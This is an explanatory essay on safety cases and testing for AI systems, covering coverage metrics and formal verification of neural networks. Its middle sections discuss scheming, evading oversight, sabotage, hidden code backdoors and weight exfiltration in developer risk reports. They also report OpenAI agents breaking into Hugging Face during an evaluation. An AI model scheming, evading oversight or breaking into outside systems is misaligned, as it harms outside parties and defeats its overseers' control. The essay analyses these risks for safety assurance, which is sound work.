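The method deals with links between stages mainly by having engineers go back and revise earlier work. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, they may tighten the requirements and collect more foggy images. They may also revise the hazard list. When doctors began using an AI tool for prostate cancer diagnosis, its developers found a hazard they had missed during design. The tool could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team returned to its original hazard analysis. This is a sensible way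 to handle an incomplete list, but the original safety case was still incomplete when clinical use began.

Paterson and colleagues restrict AMLAS mainly to networks that learn from examples with known correct answers, and say that large language models are not their main concern. Developers can label each image with the signs it contains, but they cannot supply a correct answer for everything that someone might ask a language model.

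### Arguing that a model cannot do the harm

Feakins and colleagues trace safety cases for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to two 2024 papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and the other by Buhl and colleagues. Both groups justified the approach by pointing to its use in other safety-critical industries. Clymer and colleagues focused on decisions to deploy a model and on catastrophes, by which they meant billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths.

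The inability argument, which is common in this work, holds that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. For example, if a new kind of cyberattack requires finding unknown flaws in software, a model that cannot find them cannot carry out the attack. The argument applies equally well to a designed program and to a network that nobody understands, because it depends only on what the system can do.

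Its evidence comes from tests in which the model fails at tasks that resemble steps towards the harm. Inferring from those failures that the model lacks the ability requires what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calls a substitution step, which turns "something measured" into "something useful". The step is valid only if the tests are no harder than the real attack and the testers got the best performance out of the model that an attacker could. If an attacker can get more out of the model with an extra software tool, the tests are weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

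Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published an inability template for cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its central claims, that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, rests directly on evidence with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues rebuilt this part of the template with explicit decompositions and side-claims, and added "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim or an inference might be wrong. Several defeaters remained unanswered, so they did not call the result a strong argument, but it did show where more work was needed.

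Google DeepMind published the most closely examined inability case in 2025. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and it concludes that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm in this way. Its core has a simple logical form:

- If the model can cause severe harm by scheming, it has both top human-level stealth and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
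- The model lacks at least one of these.
- Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Six outside reviewers did so in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), after about four person-months of work, focusing on the premise that severe harm requires so much stealth. This is a completeness claim, because it rules out every route to harm that needs less. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers replied with two costly accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four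 million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

Knight Capital's loss is a weaker example than the reviewers suggest, because it was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were also accidents, whereas the safety case is about deliberate sabotage. But a company whose checks miss an accidental fault might also miss the same fault if a model had planted it, so the CrowdStrike example does weaken DeepMind's premise.

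The reviewers also found that the case did not define the system well. They could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, its long-term memory and the safeguards around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. An inability argument avoids questions about a network's interior, but it still needs a clear definition of what the system includes, because a model that cannot do something alone may be able to do it with the right tools.

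### Recent reports from AI developers

AI companies have begun to publish such arguments about their own models, usually called risk reports. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that Opus 4 probably had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic found these general points reassuring but insufficient, so it also separately analyzed each of "the most salient pathways" to harm. These pathways stood out to the analysts, but there may be others.

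Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) turns that qualification into a numbered claim. Its section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, has eight main claims, and Claim 7 is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, reconstructs the argument. Anthropic lists eight pathways, such as weakening safety research, hiding backdoors in code or copying the model's weights to outside computers. It then divides the total risk into naturally arising misalignment that acts through these pathways, naturally arising misalignment that acts through others, and misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Claim 7, which concerns p_other in the notation above, states that the risk from other pathways is low.

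The post describes the support for this claim, Claim 7, as unsatisfying, and sums it up as Anthropic having tried its best to think of pathways. According to the contents list, Claim 7 takes up about two pages, compared with about twelve for the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, though length is a poor guide to quality. It is hard to know what stronger evidence for completeness would look like. The claim does have its own numbered heading, which makes it easy for critics to find.

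The claims also depend on one another. Claim 1, an inability claim, is that the models probably cannot evade Anthropic's oversight to any great extent. Several later claims rely on the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none, which is reasonable only if Claim 1 is true. If Claim 1 is false, those later claims all lose much of their support.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and say that they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Since August it has rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. In its system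 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI is more tentative about the term "safety case". It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It still wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges the company's safeguards by stage: isolation during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public can use it.

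### Two criticisms and a reply

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that much of the work on frontier models uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. Their main complaint is that developers justify deployment after the fact. A developer trains a model, tests it, fails to find a serious problem and then argues that the model can be released. In aerospace, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

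The comparison is fair as a description of the two practices, but an AI developer cannot fully imitate the aerospace engineer. The engineer can calculate how much more load a thicker beam will carry. Removing texts about weapons from the training data is a sensible safety decision, but the developer has to test the model to find out how much difference it made. A record of careful decisions would strengthen a safety case for a frontier model, though tests of behaviour would probably still provide most of its support.

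They also object to splitting up stages that affect one another. Hilton and colleagues, for example, had proposed a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training. An incident in July 2026 supports the concern about narrow scope. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safety case that covered only deployment would have left out that evaluation, even though it harmed an outside company.

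However, Feakins and colleagues divide their own example by stage too. Their top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under it they place two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for each they argue separately about development, deployment and the period afterwards. Unlike Hilton and colleagues' proposal, their example puts all the stages in one argument, where a reader can see if a problem passes between them. So the objection is best understood as a demand for the missing side condition. Their example would need one as well, because its two hazards, chosen as illustrations, do not cover every way to cause a catastrophe.

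Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, make the more basic criticism that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, none of which frontier models have. Traditional cases typically divide the top claim into claims about components, processes and operating conditions. Developers discover many of a frontier model's capabilities only after training, and changing its prompt or tools can alter the risk.

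Part of this contrast is too sharp. Lee and colleagues say that traditional cases depend on the same inputs producing the same outputs, and the single-network brake meets this condition, since with fixed weights it gives the same command whenever it receives the same image. But nobody can work out from a design what it will do with a new image. How much each of the three premises matters also depends on the kind of argument. A stable architecture matters most for arguments by component, while an argument by hazard depends on known failure modes. Every kind of argument needs a boundary, as the review of DeepMind's case showed, but people can draw one around a trained network by deciding which tools and users to include.

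The usual reply is that safety cases don't prescribe an architecture. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves developers to show how they have met them. The GSN standard's definition, quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), calls for a compelling argument that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". It does not mention components. On this view, some safety cases assume a designed modular structure, but the method does not require one.

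The reply is correct, but it helps some systems more than others. The makers of the single-network brake can argue by hazard instead of by component, because road accidents provide decades of evidence about how braking goes wrong, however the car is designed inside. A developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable record for most of the model's uses. With no design to examine either, that developer has to argue that the list of hazards is complete based largely on what the people who wrote it could imagine.

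## Component testing and structural coverage

When a safety case makes a claim about a single component, the evidence usually comes from tests. Engineers test components separately before they test them together, and for critical software they also measure how much of the code the tests run. Both practices work best when every part of the system has a known purpose.

### Unit tests and integration tests

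A unit is the smallest component that engineers specify and test separately. A unit can fail a test only if someone has specified what it should do. In the braking system with separate components, one unit might calculate the time to collision from a distance and a closing speed. A tester enters 40 metres and 10 metres per second and expects four seconds. If the unit returns 0.25, the programmer has probably divided speed by distance.

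Testing this unit is much easier than testing the whole car. It has only two inputs, so a tester can quickly try a closing speed of zero or a pedestrian who is moving away. If a test fails, the engineers have only a few lines of code to check. If the unit passes but the assembled car brakes late, they can look for the cause elsewhere first.

Integration tests check whether units work together. Suppose the detector measures distances from the camera behind the windscreen, while the time calculation needs them measured from the front bumper. Each unit meets its own specification, but the calculation uses a distance about two metres too long. Testing the two units together can reveal the mismatch, and the interface description helps engineers decide which unit to change.

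ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires these practices. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) quotes the 2011 edition, which requires unit tests to show that a unit complies with its design specification and to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality". The first requirement explicitly assumes that every unit has a specification. The second is harder to meet, because testers mostly check for behaviour they have thought of, so the standard also requires engineers to measure structural coverage.

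### What coverage shows about a program

Structural coverage is the share of a program's internal elements that a set of tests exercises. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. Engineers can write tests from the requirements, run them, and then check which code never ran.

Suppose the tests of a brake controller never run ten lines of its code. If the testers overlooked a requirement, such as what to do when a sensor fails, they need to add a test. If the lines do something necessary that nobody wrote down, a requirement is missing. If the lines serve no purpose in the car, like an old maintenance routine that releases the brake pressure, the engineers should remove or disable them. The engineers can't determine which explanation is right from coverage alone, but they can by reading the code and the requirements.

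Coverage can also help testers find errors, for two reasons that Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) give in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. Ideally, inputs that exercise the same part of a program either all cause an error or all avoid it, so testers can skip near-duplicates. Aiming for high coverage also leads testers to seldom-used parts of the program, which may contain rare errors.

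Aviation guidance uses a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical software. It concerns decisions that depend on several conditions. Suppose a car should brake if "(A and B) or C" is true, where A means that a pedestrian is in the way, B that the time to collision is under four seconds, and C that the driver is pressing the pedal. There are eight combinations of true and false. MC/DC requires tests showing, for each condition, that changing it alone can change the decision. Four tests are enough:

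| Test | A | B | C | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | false | true | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 2 and 4 only in C. The decision changes within each pair. Suppose the programmer forgot B and wrote "A or C". Branch coverage needs only one test for each outcome, so tests 1 and 2 satisfy it, and the faulty program passes both. Test 3 exposes the mistake, because the program brakes for a pedestrian who is still far away.

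The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests. The tester can fill in the last column of the table because A, B and C have meanings and the requirement defines how the car should respond to them.

### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

A very small network shows what happens without such meanings. It has one input x, two neurons and the output

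f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1)

where relu, as before, turns negative numbers into zero. The requirement is that the output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 5.

Suppose a tester tries x = 2. The first neuron gives 2 and the second gives 1, so the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 and the test passes. Both neurons were active, so this one test achieved full coverage. But at x = 5 the output is 5 − 2 × 4 = −3. The output is 2 − x for every x above 1, so the network violates its requirement everywhere between 2 and 5, which is three fifths of the permitted range.

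A stricter kind of coverage doesn't help. If the tester adds x = 0 and x = 0.5, the three tests include every on-off combination that the two neurons can produce, and all three pass. The inputs 2 and 5 activate the same neurons, but only one of the outputs is acceptable. Inputs that exercise the same part of this network can differ in whether they succeed, whereas in a program they would ideally succeed or fail together.

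A short program that computed the same formula could also pass these tests with full branch coverage, because full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct. But a reviewer who found the instruction "return 2 − x" in that program could ask which requirement it served. If this network had been trained, the same question about its second neuron would have no answer, because nobody would have decided what the neuron was for.

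The test that finds the fault, x = 5, comes from the requirement, whose range ends at 5. Testing the ends of a range is a standard technique that doesn't require looking inside the network.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

Ordinary code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, because much the same code runs for every input. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), the fraction of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test. In their experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

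These percentages depend heavily on the threshold t, which the tester chooses. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that a standard set of 10,000 images achieved 100% coverage of one image-recognition network with a threshold of 0, but 14% with a threshold of 0.75. No requirement for the network determined which threshold was right. The network classified only 68.7% of these images correctly, even though they achieved full coverage at the lower threshold.

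Very few inputs can be enough to satisfy a low threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% structural coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

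When tests leave a neuron uncovered, engineers can't tell whether they lack a test, lack a requirement or have found an unintended function. They can search for an input that activates the neuron, but that input may be unrelated to any requirement.

In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to adapt MC/DC by treating a neuron as a "decision" and the neurons in the layer before it as its "conditions". The version closest to MC/DC requires two inputs such that switching from one to the other changes the signs of the decision neuron and one condition neuron, but leaves the sign of every other neuron in the condition's layer unchanged. They took this as evidence that the condition independently affects the decision.

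However, keeping a sign is much weaker than keeping a value, as the paper's worked example shows. The decision neuron's total is 2a − 7b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three neurons in the previous layer. For the first input, a is 0.4 and the others are 0, so the total is 0.8. For the second, b is 2 and the others are 0, so the total is −14. The pair counts as covering the influence of a, because a's neuron switched off while b's neuron, by the paper's definition, kept its sign. Yet the change in b caused 14 of the 14.8 drop in the total. If only a had changed, the total would have been 0, which the definition doesn't count as a change of sign. In the braking table, by contrast, B and C keep the same values while A changes.

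A coverage measure could still be useful if tests with higher coverage found more errors. Sun and colleagues found errors with tests they generated to raise coverage. These errors were adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such successes probably came from the deliberate search for adversarial examples, not from the coverage.

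Coverage also depends on the number of tests, since adding almost any input can raise it. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured a finer kind of coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. With 5,000 ordinary images, coverage was 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images raised it to 64.5%. They then compared test sets of equal size across nine combinations of network and data. Structural coverage generally had at best a weak positive relationship with the share of inputs that revealed errors. A measure of how much the network's activity differed from its activity on the training data did better, with at least a moderate relationship in more than half of the combinations.

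Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested what happens when people try to maximise coverage. They modified two methods of generating adversarial images to also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two versions of NVIDIA's steering network. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and finding errors, while 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to be less realistic when coverage was higher. They conclude that neuron coverage is a poor target for generating tests, but not that it is useless. They also point out that researchers have found a similar lack of correlation for code coverage in ordinary programs. That finding matters less for code coverage, because engineers can still use it to find code that nobody can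 explain.

More elaborate measures have created new problems. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the spread of neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the same four tests score 100 in one order and 62.5 in another. In experiments on real networks, changing the order of the tests could lower the score by up to about 10%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when they have tested enough.

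Most of this work concerned images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined seven coverage measures on language models with up to 7 billion weights. For tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, they took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered sets. The noisy set contained changes that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and the erroneous set contained changes that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine".

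The noisy texts and the erroneous texts raised coverage by nearly the same amount. One measure counts neurons whose output goes outside the range seen in training. In one type of model, the noisy texts raised it by 21.6 percentage points and the erroneous texts by 22.1. On average, the erroneous texts added only 0.32 points more coverage than the noisy ones. A tester who saw coverage rise would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the new tests had found mistakes.

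Coverage was better at detecting repetitive tests. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made up largely of slightly altered copies of a few texts. On the classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets by variety as expected in 26 of 33 configurations, and by how well they represented different categories in 30 of 33. Kim and colleagues object to judging coverage measures this way, because diversity and coverage are different. Still, it is useful to know that a test set is repetitive, even if a varied set can miss an important requirement.

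Testers can also use a network's internal activity to choose which inputs people should label. Li and colleagues used activity in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output, to select a representative sample. They needed about half as many labelled inputs as with random sampling to estimate a network's accuracy equally precisely. This method doesn't require any neuron to have a purpose, but it estimates how often the network is right and does not account for what is inside it.

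### How much of the car standard carries over

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the car standard, of which 34 apply to units and the rest to the architecture. They judged that about 40% of the unit techniques, roughly 14, do not apply to trained networks at all. That leaves about 20, some of which need adapting.

Techniques that treat the unit as a closed box, such as testing boundary values, carry over unchanged. So does fault injection, in which engineers damage a unit, for example by breaking connections or changing weights at random, to see what happens. A walk-through, in which people read the implementation step by step, would need adapting. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes does not apply to a network. The number of techniques that carry over may make the situation look better than it is, because most of the highly recommended ones that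 carry over unchanged belong to the less strict safety grades.

Salay and Czarnecki later went through the software requirements one by one, this time counting 83 methods. They calculated what share of the verification and testing methods would remain usable if engineers lacked a specification or could not interpret the implementation. The shares below are weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each method.

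| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but engineers cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Verification here mainly means inspecting and analysing the implementation, and most of that work depends on understanding its internals. Testing depends much more on having a specification. People can therefore test a component like SMIRK's pedestrian recogniser against its numerical limits, even though they cannot interpret its weights.

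But passing a test means something different for a trained network. Engineers can correct a programmed unit until it makes no errors on known inputs, and the standard treats every remaining failure as serious. Networks normally make some errors on their test data, and SMIRK's specification allows for this. A network may also pass for the wrong reason, for instance by recognising the zebra crossing under a pedestrian's feet rather than the pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose requiring engineers to establish why each test passed or failed, which again means understanding how the network works internally.

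They also suggested that neuron coverage and the adapted versions of MC/DC could serve the purpose of the standard's coverage requirement. This was reasonable in 2018, but later studies have given it little support. According to the 2011 standard, measuring coverage should help show that "there is no unintended functionality". This assumes, without saying so, that engineers can say what each element of the implementation is for. If they can't, a tester can cover every neuron and still not know whether the network does something it shouldn't.

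The estimate of about 20 usable techniques also assumes that each network is one unit in a programmed architecture. The single-network brake has no such architecture. Engineers cannot develop and test its pedestrian recognition separately before connecting it to the rest, so unit, integration and system testing become the same test, from camera images to brake commands. They could call the whole network one unit, but the standard limits the size of components and requires the contents of each to be closely related, partly to prevent this.

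Both assessments concern the 2011 edition. ISO revised it in 2018 and in 2024 published ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The counts therefore measure how well an established set of techniques fits trained networks, not what carmakers must do now.

Aviation has not yet had to agree on what would replace MC/DC for a trained network, because MC/DC is meant for the most critical software and regulators have so far avoided that case. Aircraft software has a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator will initially not accept trained networks at levels A and B. The committee writing a joint European and American standard also planned to cover only levels C and D in its first version.

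### Testing a language model topic by topic

Developers often report a language model's results separately for medicine, law, mathematics and programming. Each set of tests covers a group of inputs, so it differs from a unit test, which covers a part of the system. The same weights may help answer questions on every topic, and the neuron selectivity measurements described earlier found no neurons devoted to academic subjects.

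Suppose a model scores well on questions about medicines and on arithmetic, but when a user asks for the dose of a medicine for a child who weighs 12 kilograms, it gives ten times the right amount. In a designed system, engineers could check what the medical component passed to the calculator and find out which of the two was wrong. The model has no declared interface between medicine and arithmetic for them to inspect. They can write more tests about children's doses, but these test the whole model on a new topic, so they are not integration tests.

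Engineers also cannot reuse topic scores the way they reuse unit test results. If they retrain a language model to improve its arithmetic, they have to check its medical answers again.

Topic tests are closer to another established technique, in which testers divide the possible inputs into classes and try a few from each. This works if the members of a class succeed or fail together. Testers need to check that assumption by experiment for a language model, because two medical questions that look alike to a doctor may get answers of very different quality. Even so, separate scores for each topic are more informative than a single average, which could hide poor results in medicine behind good results in programming.

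Real unit testing becomes possible when developers build a system around the model. A medical assistant might use a database of medicines, a calculator for doses and a program that rejects any dose above a fixed limit. Each has a purpose and an interface, so engineers can test the calculator with a patient weight of 12 kilograms and know what the answer should be. They can also test whether the language model, as one component among several, passes the right medicine and weight to the calculator.

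## Specifications and formal verification

Tests check one input at a time, so most inputs remain untried even after many tests pass. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated range. Such a proof requires a specification, and if the specification is bad, even a flawless proof does not help show that the system is safe.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

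Bloomfield and Rushby call their three verification tasks *intent* (the specifications meet the requirements), *correctness* (the implementation meets the specifications) and *innocuity* (anything not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm). They base the scheme on properties others have proposed for certifying civil aircraft in the United States.

Each task makes use of the design. The braking system with separate components must stop the car before it hits anyone, but no single component can do this. To verify intent, engineers therefore have to show that the car stops if the detector, planner and controller all meet their specifications. To verify correctness, they check each component against its own specification, which is much less work than examining the whole system at once. To verify innocuity, they examine only the code they cannot trace to any requirement.

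Bloomfield and Rushby define both intent and correctness as "subject to properties of the architecture", so the premise about architecture is explicit. Their definition of innocuity also depends on an unstated premise, that engineers can tell which parts of the implementation they derived from the requirements. Traceability records make this possible for ordinary software.

A trained network has no such records for its weights, because training adjusted all of them to lower the same loss. If an engineer argues that every weight derives from the requirements, since the team chose the loss and training data with them in mind, no weights are left to examine and the network passes without anyone looking for unwanted behaviour. It is safer to say that no weight derives from a requirement, but then engineers must examine the entire network instead of a few untraced parts.

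A network that only turns images into brake commands can do harm only through those commands, which is an advantage over a conventional program, where a stray routine can overwrite another component's memory. If engineers could prove that the command was acceptable for every possible image, they would not need a separate check for innocuity. Proving a partial specification would not be enough, because a network proven to brake for every pedestrian might also brake for advertising posters.

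### Refinement and contracts

Engineers rarely prove in one step that a program meets a top-level requirement. Instead they use refinement, replacing a specification with a more detailed one that permits nothing the earlier one ruled out. If B(S) is the set of behaviours that a specification S permits, a complete chain looks like this:

B(program) ⊆ B(Sₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ B(S₂) ⊆ B(S₁)

For example, S₁ might require the car to stop before it reaches a person standing in its lane. On a dry road at 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 23.6 metres to stop. S₂ could therefore require full braking to begin while the person is at least 24 metres away. Later specifications would restate this in terms of sensor readings and brake pressures. The single-network brake has no specifications between the requirement and the weights, so engineers would have to prove in a single step that the network meets the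 requirement.

Engineers can give each component of a system an assume-guarantee contract, a specification of the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy G". *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the simplest rule for combining these contracts. To prove that a system has some property, engineers prove that one part has it under an assumption, then prove that the rest of the system satisfies that assumption. The main difficulty is finding an assumption that works for both proofs.

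Suppose the car is travelling at 70 km/h in daylight towards someone standing in its lane. The two contracts could be:

- Detector: if the person is within 50 metres, the planner always has a distance that is correct to within 1 metre and at most 0.2 seconds old.
- Planner and brakes: if the planner always has such a distance, the car stops before it reaches the person.

The planner requests full braking as soon as the reported distance falls to 32 metres. In the worst case, the distance it has been relying on is 1 metre too long and 0.2 seconds old, and the car covers 3.9 metres in that time. When braking begins, the true distance is therefore at least

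32 − 1 − 3.9 = 27.1 metres

The car needs 23.6 metres, so it stops with 3.5 metres to spare. This proves the second contract without knowing how the detector works. If the detector meets its own contract, the car stops for anyone standing in its lane in daylight. The contracts also address the timing mismatch in the earlier example, where the planner treated old positions as current. A contract that assumed current positions would not match the detector's guarantee, and the engineers would find the problem by comparing the two contracts.

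When a single network handles both perception and braking, engineers can write the overall contract, which requires the car to stop if a person is in the lane. They cannot write a contract for an intermediate distance estimate, because nobody designed any signal inside the network to represent distance. Researchers might be able to decode a distance from the network's activity, but the brake command might hardly depend on it.

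One can still cut a trained network into pieces and calculate contracts for them. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes a tool called CoVeNN that does this to save memory. In the paper's worked example, a small network has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and the tool must prove that the first output always exceeds the second. CoVeNN cuts the network in two and shows that the first half keeps one neuron between −4 and 4 and another between −7 and 7. It then shows that, for all values in those ranges, the second half produces a first output larger than the second. In tests with seven networks and 140 specifications, CoVeNN verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools.

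The logic is the same as for the detector and the planner, but the contracts have a different role. The tool computed the range "between −4 and 4" from one set of trained weights. The range doesn't describe the neuron's purpose, so an engineer could not use it to decide whether the first half of the network was faulty.

### Proving a property of a whole network

Engineers don't need a specification of a network's parts to prove something about its output. Take the two-neuron network from the discussion of coverage, f(x) = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1), whose output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 5. For each combination of neurons that are on and off, the formula becomes a straight line:

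- From 0 to 1, only the first neuron is on, so f(x) = x, which is never negative.
- From 1 to 5, both neurons are on, so f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is negative for every x above 2.

The network therefore fails its requirement, and any x above 2 is a counterexample. The tests with full coverage missed this fault. Finding it took only the weights and the output requirement, without knowing what either neuron was for.

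Verification is difficult because a network with n neurons of this kind has up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 1,024 for ten and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case.

Verification tools avoid checking most of the cases by calculating bounds. Suppose x is only permitted to range from 0 to 2, where the network meets its requirement. The first neuron's output then lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so f(x) must lie between 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that f(x) is never negative, because an output of −2 would require x to be 0 for the first neuron and 2 for the second at once.

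Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that an incomplete method would stop there and return "unknown", while a complete method splits the problem and tries again. Splitting this problem at x = 1 gives each half a simple formula, x or 2 − x, and neither is negative between 0 and 2. In a larger network, many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the range, so the tool doesn't have to split on them, but the worst case is still exponential.

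Memory is another limit. The best tools run on graphics processors, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take about 4 gigabytes. They nearly halved the peak memory for such a network by dividing the calculation between two processors, but in deeper networks this made the bounds much looser. Dividing only the storage of the weights left the bounds unchanged but saved less, between 34% and 39% of peak memory on the networks they tested.

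### From aircraft advisories to images

Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each had 300 neurons and used the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds to select either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

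Because these inputs have physical meanings, people could write specifications for them. One required the network to advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Reluplex proved this for the only network the specification applied to. Another set an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" (lower scores are better) when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of about four and a half days, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's output didn't match the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

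A specification can fail to capture what was intended, so it needs its own check. One specification required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found violations in 35 networks, but the specification was mistaken. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may have been a turn.

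Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that thirteen tools competed on such problems in July 2026. The ACAS Xu networks were among the smaller ones, and the tools had about two minutes for each problem.

| Network | Approximate number of weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label |
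| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of distances, angles and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change, from a single pixel to all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This is impressive progress since Reluplex, but the success rate depends on which problems people submit. The vision transformers, for example, are deliberately shallow and narrow versions of a design used in larger models, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

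The tools also make mistakes. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94 such answers. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit could pass in the proof and fail in the car. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

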